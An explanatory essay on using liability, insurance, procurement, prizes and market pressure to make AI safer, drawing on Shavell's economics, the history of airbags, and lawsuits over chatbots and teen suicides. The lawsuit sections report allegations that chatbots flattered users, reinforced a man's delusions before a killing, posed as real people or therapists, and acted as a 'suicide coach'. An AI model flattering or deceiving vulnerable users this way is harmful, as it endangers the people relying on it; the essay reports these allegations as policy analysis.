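# Using commercial incentives to make AI safer instead of halting its development

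## Why profit alone buys too little safety, and what could change that

Commercial incentives for artificial intelligence (AI) safety tie a company's profit to how safe its AI systems are. Examples include lawsuits that cost a company money after an accident, lower insurance premiums for careful companies, government contracts with safety terms, cash prizes for safety inventions, and customers who leave after a bad failure. Supporters argue that if safe systems earn more and harmful ones lose money, companies will choose to put more staff and computing power into safety, and development can continue.

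The rival approach is to set hard limits, rules that forbid an activity or product either outright or until the company meets certain conditions, however much the company would pay to go ahead. Much of the support for such rules comes from people who expect the worst harms to be enormous. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), which proposes making AI companies liable for one another's disasters, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent. No one could collect damages after such an event, which is one reason some people want development to stop.

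A halt is only the most extreme kind of prohibition. A milder kind requires a regulator to approve a product before it goes on sale, as with new medicines. Licensing does much the same for companies. A law can also ban one use of AI but not others, or cap the computing power used to train a model. A government that rejects a halt may still want to require approval before release, and it can combine this with heavy damages for any harm that follows. Some prohibitions also support liability. For example, a law may let only companies with large assets run a dangerous activity, so that somebody can pay for the damage it causes.

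### Costs that fall on other people

The economic case for intervening, by either route, starts from the externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so the company causing it does not count it. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the field by a Harvard professor of law and economics, uses the standard example of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of damage to a neighbour, which a $100 scrubber would prevent. With no law on the matter, the factory saves $100 by not installing the scrubber, and the neighbour loses $1,000.

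In principle, the neighbour could pay the factory between $100 and $1,000 to install the scrubber, and both would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase made this point famous in 1960. Such bargains fail when the victims are numerous, do not know that they face a risk, or cannot tell in advance who will injure them. For example, someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using an AI tool never dealt with the company that built the tool, and had no occasion to offer it money for better safeguards.

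Customers can do more than strangers to make products safer, provided they see the danger. If buyers know how risky each company's product is, they will treat the likely cost of injury as part of the price, and Shavell shows that companies will then compete to be safer without any law. If buyers know only the average risk of such products, a company that spends on safety cannot charge more for it, so in his model no company spends anything on safety. If buyers underestimate even the average, they also buy too much of the product. People who use an AI system every day quickly learn how often it gets facts wrong, but they have no comparable way to learn about a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

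Competition among frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, adds to the problem. The first lab to sell a much better model may win a large share of the market and easier access to capital, so a lab that moves people and computing power from capabilities to safety risks falling behind one that does not. Friedman argues that each lab will cut corners even if all of them would prefer to slow down. He adds that rivals can copy tools for alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with what its makers intend) once they are released, so the lab that pays for the research keeps only a fraction of the benefit.

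### Five levers

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, under one of two main rules. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful, although in product law the victim usually has to show that the product had a defect. In Shavell's basic model, both rules lead to the same precautions as long as the company can pay and its victims always sue. A strictly liable company expects to pay for every accident, so it takes any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A company under negligence takes whatever care the courts require, because it then owes nothing.

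A court applying strict liability needs to know only how large the harm was, while a court applying negligence must also decide how much care would have been right, which is hard for a technology with few settled practices. Negligence also does less to limit the amount of risky activity, because people who take enough care owe nothing for the harm they still cause. Careful drivers occasionally hit people, but if they don't owe anything for those accidents, they have no financial reason to drive less. Similarly, an AI developer that met the courts' standard of care would have no financial reason to release a risky model to fewer people, or to leave it unbuilt.

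Insurance converts a possible future bill into a price that the company pays now. An insurer who would have to cover the loss has reasons to inspect the company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it at all. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the outcome depends on whether the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard, which they do not always do. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, which gives this concession some weight. The outcome also depends heavily on what the insurer can observe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) contrasts a safety device, which an insurer can verify cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. Much of AI safety work, such as responding seriously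 to a worrying test result, looks similarly hard for an insurer to judge.

Governments and large organisations can use procurement to require safety features before any harm occurs, without having to prove in court that anybody suffered. They write a feature into the contract, and a company that wants the money has to build it. Other customers may then get the feature too, since one version of a product is often cheaper to maintain than two. But buyers can use the same power to demand whatever they want, which may not be more safety.

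Prizes pay developers for useful inventions rather than charging them for harm. They help with the copying problem Friedman describes, because the inventor gets the money even if every rival then uses the invention for free. But the sponsor has to define success in advance, and precisely enough that a useless entry cannot win, which is easier for a vaccine than for a claim that a model is trustworthy.

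The remaining source of pressure is customers, who may pay more for a reliable product or leave after a failure. This pressure doesn't depend on courts or officials, and it is strongest when the person who suffers from a failure also chose the product. Trout argues that market pressure already supplements the law for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own users, but that it does least about catastrophes that harm outsiders.

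### Pricing one precaution

A company can profit by skipping a precaution that is worth its cost to society. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and a $20 million precaution would cut that chance to 2%. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the harm, would fall from $100 million to $20 million. Spending $20 million would therefore spare society $80 million in expected harm. Whether the company gains depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. The table assumes strict liability.

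| Company's position | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does it pay $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $100 million | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million | No |
| Can pay in full, but only one victim in five wins compensation | $20 million | $4 million | $16 million | No |

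The arithmetic follows a formula from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company picks the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that spending, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm, and *y* is what the company owns. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since nobody can collect more than the company has. With the numbers above, a company that is certain to face a suit buys the precaution only if it has more than $250 million to lose. A company that can pay everything buys it only if the chance of a suit exceeds 25%. The two weaknesses also multiply. Assets of $500 million would be enough on their own, and so would a 40% chance of a suit, but a company with both saves just $16 million and declines.

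Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could cause. Even a large company is judgment-proof if the potential harm is large enough. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. Because the company can lose no more than its assets, it may build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. It also has little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Every AI lab is in the electricity company's position, because none could pay the full damages from the largest disasters that people fear from AI.

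Some victims never get to court, which is a separate failure from a company being unable to pay full damages. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticise earlier economists for treating the two as one. The two failures need different remedies, because easier lawsuits would do nothing about the company with $100 million, and the victims of the company in the table's last row would still not win if it had more money to pay them.

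Negligence works slightly better than strict liability when a company is short of money. Suppose the company has $220 million and a court would regard the $20 million precaution as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the company's expected bill by only $17.6 million, because a 2% chance of losing everything remains, so the company does not buy it. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole expected bill of $22 million, so the company buys it. If the company has less than $200 million, the precaution is not worth buying under either rule.

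A tax on the risk itself would influence even companies with fewer assets. A government could charge the company each project's expected harm in advance, $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. Even the company with $100 million would then take the precaution, because its total cost would be $40 million instead of $100 million. Shavell includes this tax among the remedies for judgment-proof companies, along with compulsory insurance, liability for richer firms that have some control over the risk, direct regulation and criminal penalties. But to set the tax, someone has to know that the chance of an accident is 10% without the precaution and 2% with it, and a new AI system may have no accident record from which to estimate those chances.

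The table also leaves out the race between labs. Suppose the precaution delays a release by a few weeks and the company loses $70 million of sales to a rival. The precaution's private cost rises to $90 million, more than the $80 million it would save, so even the fully liable company would skip it. The public loses very little from the delay, since customers buy a similar product from the rival. A rule that held every lab to the same precaution would prevent most of those lost sales, which is probably the best economic argument for regulating competitors together instead of relying on each one's exposure to lawsuits.

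### When lawsuits work better than rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to administer.

When a company understands its own risks better than an official does, that is a reason to prefer liability to safety rules, because liability lets the company choose its precautions. This is roughly the situation in AI. Frontier labs generally have more technical expertise and resources than their regulators, as Friedman notes. A rule that applies only to models above a fixed size could also miss smaller ones that later become dangerous. Companies' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer safety rules, as the worked example explains. A safety rule binds a poor company as tightly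 as a rich one if the regulator can enforce it.

The chance of a suit depends on whether victims can trace the harm to its source. Shavell's example is lung cancer that might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Other harms take years to appear, or spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. AI can produce all these kinds of harm, as well as some that are easy to trace, like a car crash. Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to visit the careful and the careless alike. Shavell (2012) added that this saving allows courts to examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do. The saving disappears when millions of people each suffer a small loss and each has to prove it.

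Some of these conditions favour liability and others favour regulation, and Shavell favoured using both in most situations. In his formal model, the regulator cannot tell dangerous companies from fairly harmless ones, so it sets the same standard for all of them, which is too strict for the harmless companies and too lax for the dangerous ones. Adding liability leads the dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then relax the standard, which benefits the harmless companies.

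Shavell illustrated this with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If the companies can also be sued, and have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit, the best standard drops to $70, and most of them choose to spend more than that. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns to $86.12. The threat of a lawsuit is then too weak to change any company's behaviour, so regulation alone works as well as regulation and liability together.

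That last result matters for AI because anyone who cites Shavell in favour of commercial incentives must also accept that liability adds little where the harm far exceeds what a company owns, as it would in a catastrophe. The model does not support a halt either, because regulation in it means a level of care that a company must meet to operate, which corresponds to the milder hard limits. The model also assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do. In an extension, Shavell considered a regulator that knows something about the danger that the companies do not, and found that the case for rules is stronger when companies underestimate the risk. He did not model a technology whose dangers neither side can measure.

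### Whether the money made the difference

Theory predicts which way a financial cost or reward should push a company, but it does not show that any particular company changed its behavior for that reason. Anyone who credits money with a safety improvement needs to establish what money was at stake, what changed in the product and when, and what else could explain the change.

A $10 million verdict matters little to a company with $10 billion in revenue, unless a thousand similar plaintiffs are waiting. As in the worked example, what the company stood to lose or gain has to be compared with the cost of the safety measure, including lost sales and delay. The change should be in the product itself, such as a new device, a different default setting or the removal of a feature, because a statement of principles costs almost nothing to publish. The date of the decision also matters, because engineers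 may have started work long before the public saw a result.

Most mistakes come from neglecting the third question. Suppose a family sues a chatbot company in March and the company adds parental controls in May. The lawsuit may not be the cause, since the engineers might have begun in January, a regulator might have opened an inquiry in February, and a competitor might have launched similar controls in April. One shocking accident often sets off the lawsuit, the newspaper coverage, the draft law and the engineers' own alarm within a few weeks, so the order in which these become public is weak evidence of which one led the company to act.

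Timing can also make the law's effect look smaller than it is. A company that expects lawsuits may fix its product before anybody files one, so the improvement seems unrelated to the law. Shavell points out that if negligence law worked perfectly, courts would never find anybody negligent, because every company would already be taking the required care. An absence of negligence findings is therefore consistent with very strong deterrence or with none.

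Comparisons are more informative than dates. If two companies have the same technology and the same press coverage, and only the one that has to pay changes its product, the payment is a plausible cause. It is more plausible still if the company drops the safety measure once the payment stops. Internal documents revealed in lawsuits can also help, since they sometimes record the sums that managers had in front of them when they decided.

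## Airbags in American cars: buyers, insurers, lawsuits and a mandate

An airbag is a nylon bag, folded into the steering wheel or dashboard, that fills with gas in about 30 milliseconds in a serious frontal crash. General Motors (GM) first sold airbags to the public in the 1974 model year, and federal law required them in every new American car from September 1997. In between, carmakers faced reluctant buyers, lawsuits, a government customer, advertising competition and several versions of a federal safety rule, so readers can compare how each affected the same product.

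### Few buyers in the 1970s

Carmakers had some reason to think that safety did not sell. In 1956, Ford promoted a package of seat belts, padded dashboards and a safer steering wheel. Ford's sales fell, and its executives blamed the campaign, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*.

GM installed enough tooling to build 100,000 airbag cars a year and offered the bags on large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs for $181 to $300. In three model years it made 10,321 airbag cars, about 3% of what the tooling allowed. The Wall Street Journal accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales. Invention & Technology finds that charge bizarre, given how much GM had invested. Both could be partly right, since GM's engineers and its dealers had different incentives.

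Early airbags also had faults. GM's crash investigators estimated that the bags cut serious injuries to drivers by 8 to 21% in frontal collisions. For passengers, they found fewer severe injuries but about a third more bruises, sprains and fractures. Eaton, a parts supplier that had worked on airbags since 1964, gave up on them in 1978, citing a limited market and the threat of product-liability suits.

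### The insurers' lawsuit

Since 1969, federal officials had wanted passive restraints, which protect people in a car without their having to do anything. They set a target date of 1972 but postponed it repeatedly. In 1977, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued a rule that let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which wrap around people as they get in or start the car. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99%, according to the case summary on FindLaw, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA decided that the rule would no longer improve safety much and repealed it before it took effect.

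State Farm and other insurers, which paid for many of the injuries, sued over the repeal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious" because NHTSA had not explained it adequately. The agency had to keep the rule or reconsider it. Suing the regulator was the insurers' biggest contribution to the airbag. Because their financial interest helped produce a rule, it is hard to count the airbag as evidence for either side of the argument between incentives and regulation.

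### What the government's order bought

During that dispute, the General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, ordered 5,000 Ford Tempo sedans with driver airbags for the 1985 model year. Ford was the only bidder. NHTSA paid the extra cost, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, put at $1,050 per car, or about $5.25 million for the whole order. The Defense Department bought another 300. The government placed a second order in 1987, for 1,500 Fords at a total price of $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

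At the delivery ceremony, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to anyone who wanted one (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). Ford did so almost at once, with an $815 option on the 1986 Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz. It had already engineered an airbag for the Tempo at the government's expense, which presumably made the option much cheaper to offer.

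Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which these cars' airbags inflated. The count included crashes of 539 police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags. No driver was known to have an injury worse than "serious", the third of six grades. Two airbags went off for no reason, both in parked, empty cars. NHTSA was reporting on its own programme, but these were simple counts, and they addressed the common worry that airbags would fail or fire at random.

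The federal orders added little to the number of airbag cars sold. The 1,500 federal Tempos of 1987 were about 1% of the airbag cars registered for that model year. Mercedes-Benz had made driver airbags standard in late 1985 without a federal order. Procurement got one large American company to build cars with airbags and gave everyone else evidence that the airbags worked, but it did not create a mass market.

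### The 1984 rule and its escape clause

In July 1984, Dole issued a new version of the passive-restraint rule. Each carmaker had to put airbags or automatic belts in 10% of its cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and all of them from September 1989. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the American population passed seat-belt laws that met certain conditions.

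Many states passed belt laws, but too few of them met the clause's conditions to cancel the airbag requirement. The clause still had a large effect. No state had a belt law in 1983, and 42 had one by May 1992. Over roughly the same period, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 14% to 59%, according to NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Occupant Protection* (1992). People who now buckled up by habit had little use for automatic belts, the airbag's main competitor, but an airbag still gave them extra protection.

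The rule also favoured airbags directly. A carmaker that installed one for the driver could leave the front passenger with an ordinary belt until September 1993, whereas a carmaker that chose automatic belts had to fit them on both sides.

### Chrysler changes its mind

Lee Iacocca had opposed airbags for most of his career. In 1970, as a Ford executive, he went with Henry Ford II to ask President Nixon for relief from the passive-restraint rules. In 1988 Chrysler, which he then ran, announced that driver airbags would become standard on several models, and by 1990 they were standard on every car it built in the United States. Iacocca appeared in television commercials to say so. Chrysler's rivals had mostly planned to use automatic belts, but according to Invention & Technology, they switched to airbags so quickly that some suppliers had trouble keeping up.

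Buyers had changed too, but so had the alternative to an airbag. In 1975, a customer who declined the airbag got a cheaper car with an ordinary belt, which he could ignore. By 1990, the alternative was an automatic belt, attached to the door or pulled along the window frame by a motor. People disliked these belts and often used them incorrectly. In a North Carolina survey that NHTSA cites, only 29% of drivers with motorised shoulder belts also fastened the separate lap belt, as they were supposed to.

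The shares below come from NHTSA's count of new-car registrations. The 1991 figures run only to the end of August that year.

| Model year | New cars with an airbag | New cars with automatic belts only | Share required to have one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.3% | 12.8% | 10% |
| 1988 | 1.9% | 26.4% | 25% |
| 1989 | 5.1% | 36.6% | 40% |
| 1990 | 28.7% | 70.1% | 100% |
| 1991 | 32.9% | 67.0% | 100% |

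Cars with either airbags or automatic belts made up 14%, 28% and 42% of new cars in the first three years, just above the federal minimum each time, so the industry as a whole installed about as much automatic protection as the government required. The share with airbags then jumped from 5% to 29% in the year the requirement rose from 40% to all cars. Carmakers had to change more than half their cars that year anyway, and they put airbags in many of them.

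In late 1991, Congress passed a law requiring driver and passenger airbags in all cars built after September 1, 1997, and in light trucks a year later. By the time it took effect, carmakers had almost finished adding them to new cars. *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane 1996), a study by an NHTSA statistician, reports that most new cars had a driver airbag by 1993, that most had two airbags by 1994, and that the "overwhelming majority" had two in the 1995 model year.

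### Lives saved, and children killed

Kahane estimated that airbags reduced drivers' risk of death by 11% across all types of crash, and that they saved 1,136 lives between 1986 and 1995, with a plausible range of 692 to 1,622. The yearly figure grew quickly as cars with airbags replaced older ones. NHTSA later estimated that airbags had saved 3,706 lives by the end of 1998, including 1,043 in that year.

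Airbags also killed people who would otherwise have survived. By July 1996, NHTSA's investigators had identified 22 children who died in low-speed crashes after a passenger airbag struck them. Some were infants in rear-facing seats, and others were unrestrained or badly restrained and had slid forward before the bag opened. By the end of 1995, passenger airbags had killed 14 of these children and saved an estimated 88 teenagers and adults. Early evidence suggested that passenger airbags raised the risk of death for children aged 12 and under.

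There had been early warnings of this danger. Ford postponed its airbag plans in 1969, partly because child-sized dummies sitting too close to the airbag had received injuries that would have been fatal to a child. GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979) warned of the danger to people out of position. Neither competition to sell airbags nor the law requiring them dealt with the problem in time. In August 1996, NHTSA proposed warning labels, cut-off switches and sensors that would turn the bag off when a child was in the seat.

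### Crash-test ratings

NHTSA has published crash-test results for new cars since 1979 so that buyers can compare models. These ratings should help sell safer cars if the main obstacle is that buyers cannot see how safe a car is. The best evidence of a commercial reward concerns Volvo. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites research showing that Volvo could charge one of the highest price premiums in the industry, and attributes this to strong crash-test performance and safety features that other makers lacked. Volvo had also advertised its safety for decades, so the test results may explain only part of the premium.

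The effect of ratings on the design of ordinary cars is harder to determine. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) includes a chapter on improvements linked to the frontal tests in cars without airbags. It lists the effects of the frontal ratings on cars with airbags, and of the side-impact ratings, as "not evaluated". After 35 years of crash-test ratings, NHTSA still had no estimate of their effect on most of the cars on the road.

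### Do lawsuits make cars safer?

Shavell's theoretical work, described earlier, treats liability as a useful tool, but he and Polinsky were much more doubtful when they reviewed the evidence on product liability. They argued that a dangerous product that sells in large numbers attracts journalists and regulators, so its maker has strong reasons to fix it even if nobody sues. Lawsuits may therefore add little, and they are expensive.

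Their evidence on cars came mostly from a 1991 study by John Graham, who tested whether the growth of liability between 1950 and 1988 was associated with fewer road deaths. He found no detectable effect. He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the exploding fuel tank of the Ford Pinto and the long delay over airbags and seat belts. He did not judge liability to have been necessary for the improvement in any of them. Carmakers had responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation, although lawsuits might have hastened some changes.

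In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that Polinsky and Shavell had given this too much weight. Graham himself concluded that liability had contributed to most of the improvements he studied. His statistical test relied on a count of reported court cases, which is a poor measure of what carmakers expected to pay. Goldberg and Zipursky also cited a 1983 publication by George Eads and Peter Reuter, whose interviews with executives of large firms indicated that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. However, the executives often could not tell which design the courts wanted. Polinsky and Shavell had left out such interviews because interviews do not measure accidents.

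The reply is right that a weak test with no clear result does not show that lawsuits are useless. Lawsuits, news coverage and regulation also feed one another, as it says, so one cannot assume that the other two would work as before without the lawsuits. But it offers no evidence that lawsuits put airbags into cars. The limited evidence on that question suggests that they held airbags back, since fear of liability helped to drive Eaton out of the business. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* describes how companies will hesitate to sell a new device, even one that is safer overall, if courts are harsher on new risks than on familiar ones. Someone hurt by an airbag has a more obvious lawsuit than someone hurt because the car had none.

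Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability apply only to harm suffered by a company's own customers, and they think the case for liability to strangers is stronger. Airbags protect the people inside the car, so the findings on car safety may not apply to AI accidents that harm outsiders.

### What moved the carmakers

Airbags spread to ordinary cars when buyers were readier to pay for safety and carmakers could no longer legally substitute belts, which were cheap and familiar. Neither demand nor a rule had been enough on its own. GM had a working airbag in 1974, but no rule forced anyone to buy it and hardly anyone did. In 1981, carmakers faced an approaching passive-restraint deadline, but they planned to meet it almost entirely with belts.

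The rule probably mattered more than the market. It determined how many cars had some form of automatic protection, and carmakers provided little more than it required. Buyers and Chrysler then determined which form prevailed. This was valuable because an agency that had tried to choose the device itself in 1984 might have faced years of further litigation, and because the companies learned that people would pay for the better one. But much of the demand for airbags came from people who wanted to avoid automatic belts, and very few cars would have had those belts without the rule.

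Invention & Technology concludes that in 1991 Congress "ratified what was already happening in the marketplace." The dates partly support this. A third of new cars had airbags before the law passed, so the law could not have caused those installations unless carmakers had guessed years earlier that it was coming. The later growth is harder to attribute to the market. From the end of 1991, anyone designing a car that would still be in production in late 1997 knew it would need two airbags, and fitting them at the next redesign was cheaper than redoing the dashboard later. The passenger-side exemption also expired in September 1993, just as the 1994 models appeared, the first model year in which most new cars had two airbags.

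Electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, raises the same difficulty. Polinsky and Shavell give it as an example of market forces because carmakers were installing it before they had to. But the newspaper report they rely on also says that it would become compulsory by 2012. Because that deadline was already set, early adoption is weak evidence that the companies would have acted without one.

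## Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Since October 2024, American families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over chatbots that they blame for suicides, self-harm and delusions. State governments began suing OpenAI in June 2026. Both companies have changed their products a good deal since the first suits, and neither faced a federal deadline as carmakers did in the 1980s. But legislators, regulators and journalists were also pressing them about the same deaths, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the changes.

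Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters. The first case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible.

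| Date | Lawsuits and politics | Changes to the products |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI gives teenagers a more restricted model and adds reminders about time spent |
| May 2025 | A federal court lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards the same day |
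| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry, and parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI adds parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a chatbot law, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model, and Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
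| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI retires GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October and November 2026 | Eight more states, then Oregon, sue OpenAI | |

### What the families have to prove

Besides negligence, the families rely on three main legal theories. Roughly, a product has a design defect if its maker could reasonably have built it more safely. Failure to warn covers dangers that the maker knew about and did not disclose. Deceptive-practices laws forbid companies from misleading customers. In *Complaint*, Raine and Raine (2025) brought the first two claims under both strict liability and negligence, and added claims for wrongful death and under California's unfair-competition law.

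Garcia's case illustrates each theory. Her design claim was that Character.AI did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Her warning claim was that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The company objected that she had not shown that she usually monitored his devices or read warnings, but the judge at the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) knew of no authority requiring her to show this. The judge accepted, for the negligence claim, that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot and was in a position to control it. Her deception claim concerned characters that insisted they were real people, some of them labelled "Therapist" or "Psychologist".

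The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others continue. These rulings did not establish that Character.AI had done anything wrong, because at that stage the judge had to treat Garcia's allegations as true and ask whether the law would then give Garcia a remedy.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs and knew from internal research that the underlying technology was dangerous. She thought this could make Google liable for aiding Character.AI. Google can pay damages for harm on this scale, which a start-up may be unable to do. If other courts agree, companies that tailor their services to AI start-ups will have a reason to find out what those start-ups are building.

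### Product or service?

In Florida, strict product liability requires a defective product. If a chatbot counts as a service, the victim has to prove negligence instead.

American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and Dungeons & Dragons, for example. The judge in Garcia's case therefore treated the app as a product where her claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in it. Under this approach, a company can be strictly liable for leaving out an age check but not for a character's remarks about death. That gives it a stronger reason to fix the software around the model than to fix the model's replies. Both companies later added age checks, although regulators also wanted them.

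Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, is harder to classify as either product design or speech. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. His estate alleges that the model reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The estate regards the model's agreeableness as a design flaw. OpenAI could answer that its output was words, which courts do not treat as a product.

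National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. It also describes a problem with design claims about a model's replies. Lawyers making such claims often point to a feasible safer design, but no programmer wrote the reply in question, and AI developers cannot fully explain why a model produced it.

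OpenAI's later improvements to ChatGPT may help the plaintiffs, because if the company could make the chatbot's replies much safer within a few months, a safer design was probably feasible. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that plaintiffs may use a later fix as evidence in a strict-liability case, though the state bars it as proof of negligence. Whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product may therefore also determine what evidence a California jury sees. A company might then hesitate to fix a fault, but with dozens of suits already filed, it would usually risk more by leaving the fault in place.

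The companies have two broader defences. They may invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people post. They can also invoke the First Amendment. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that it protects chatbot output and would probably defeat most of the claims, including negligence. The judge in Garcia's case was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, because she thought the defendants had relied on analogies with video games and social media without explaining why a model's words are expressive. Her reasoning does not bind other judges, and an appeal court will probably never review it because the case settled.

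### Why Character.AI shut out teenagers

The strongest evidence that lawsuits changed Character.AI's product is the timing of its restricted model for teenagers, which the company announced in December 2024, less than two months after Garcia sued and a few days after the Texas families did. The FTC's inquiry, the Senate hearing and California's law were still months away. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of the announcement, but by then engineers must already have built most of the new features. Newspapers had covered Setzer's death widely, though mostly because his mother had sued.

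Those changes left teenagers free to hold open-ended conversations with AI characters. Character.AI ended these conversations only in the autumn of 2025, when it was under pressure from the courts, regulators and lawmakers. The court had refused to dismiss Garcia's case in May. In September, the FTC demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on October 13. Two senators introduced a bill on October 28 to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chats for minors the next day.

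The company cannot have made such a decision overnight, but it had probably expected the bill or something like it. A company gives up less by turning away a group of customers if it expects the law to take them away soon. In announcing the decision, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits. This omission is only weak evidence that the lawsuits were unimportant, because a company negotiating with bereaved families has good reason not to say that their lawsuits changed its product.

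The litigation also contributed to the political pressure. In September, Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about chatbot memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Her exhibits included her own complaint and the company's motion to dismiss it. If she had not sued, the senators would have had no motion to read, and she might not have testified. California's law lets people harmed by a violation sue the company, so it combines a rule with a commercial incentive.

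The lawsuits probably produced the 2024 restrictions and contributed to the 2025 ban. The ban was a much larger concession, and it came only when legislators were threatening to impose one.

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supports Garcia's case. The company had said that fewer than a tenth of its users were under 18, which would put the number affected below two million. But that share was based on the ages users gave when they signed up, and children often lie about their age. It is unclear how much revenue the company lost. Teenagers may buy fewer subscriptions than adults, but some would have become paying customers as adults.

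Nolan reports that Character.AI and Google did not disclose the terms of the settlement or admit liability. Other AI companies therefore cannot tell what a similar case would cost them, and the public will not see the internal documents a trial might have revealed.

### What OpenAI had already started

OpenAI posted its list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Its engineers cannot have worked out those plans in a few hours, so either the work was already under way or the company knew the suit was coming.

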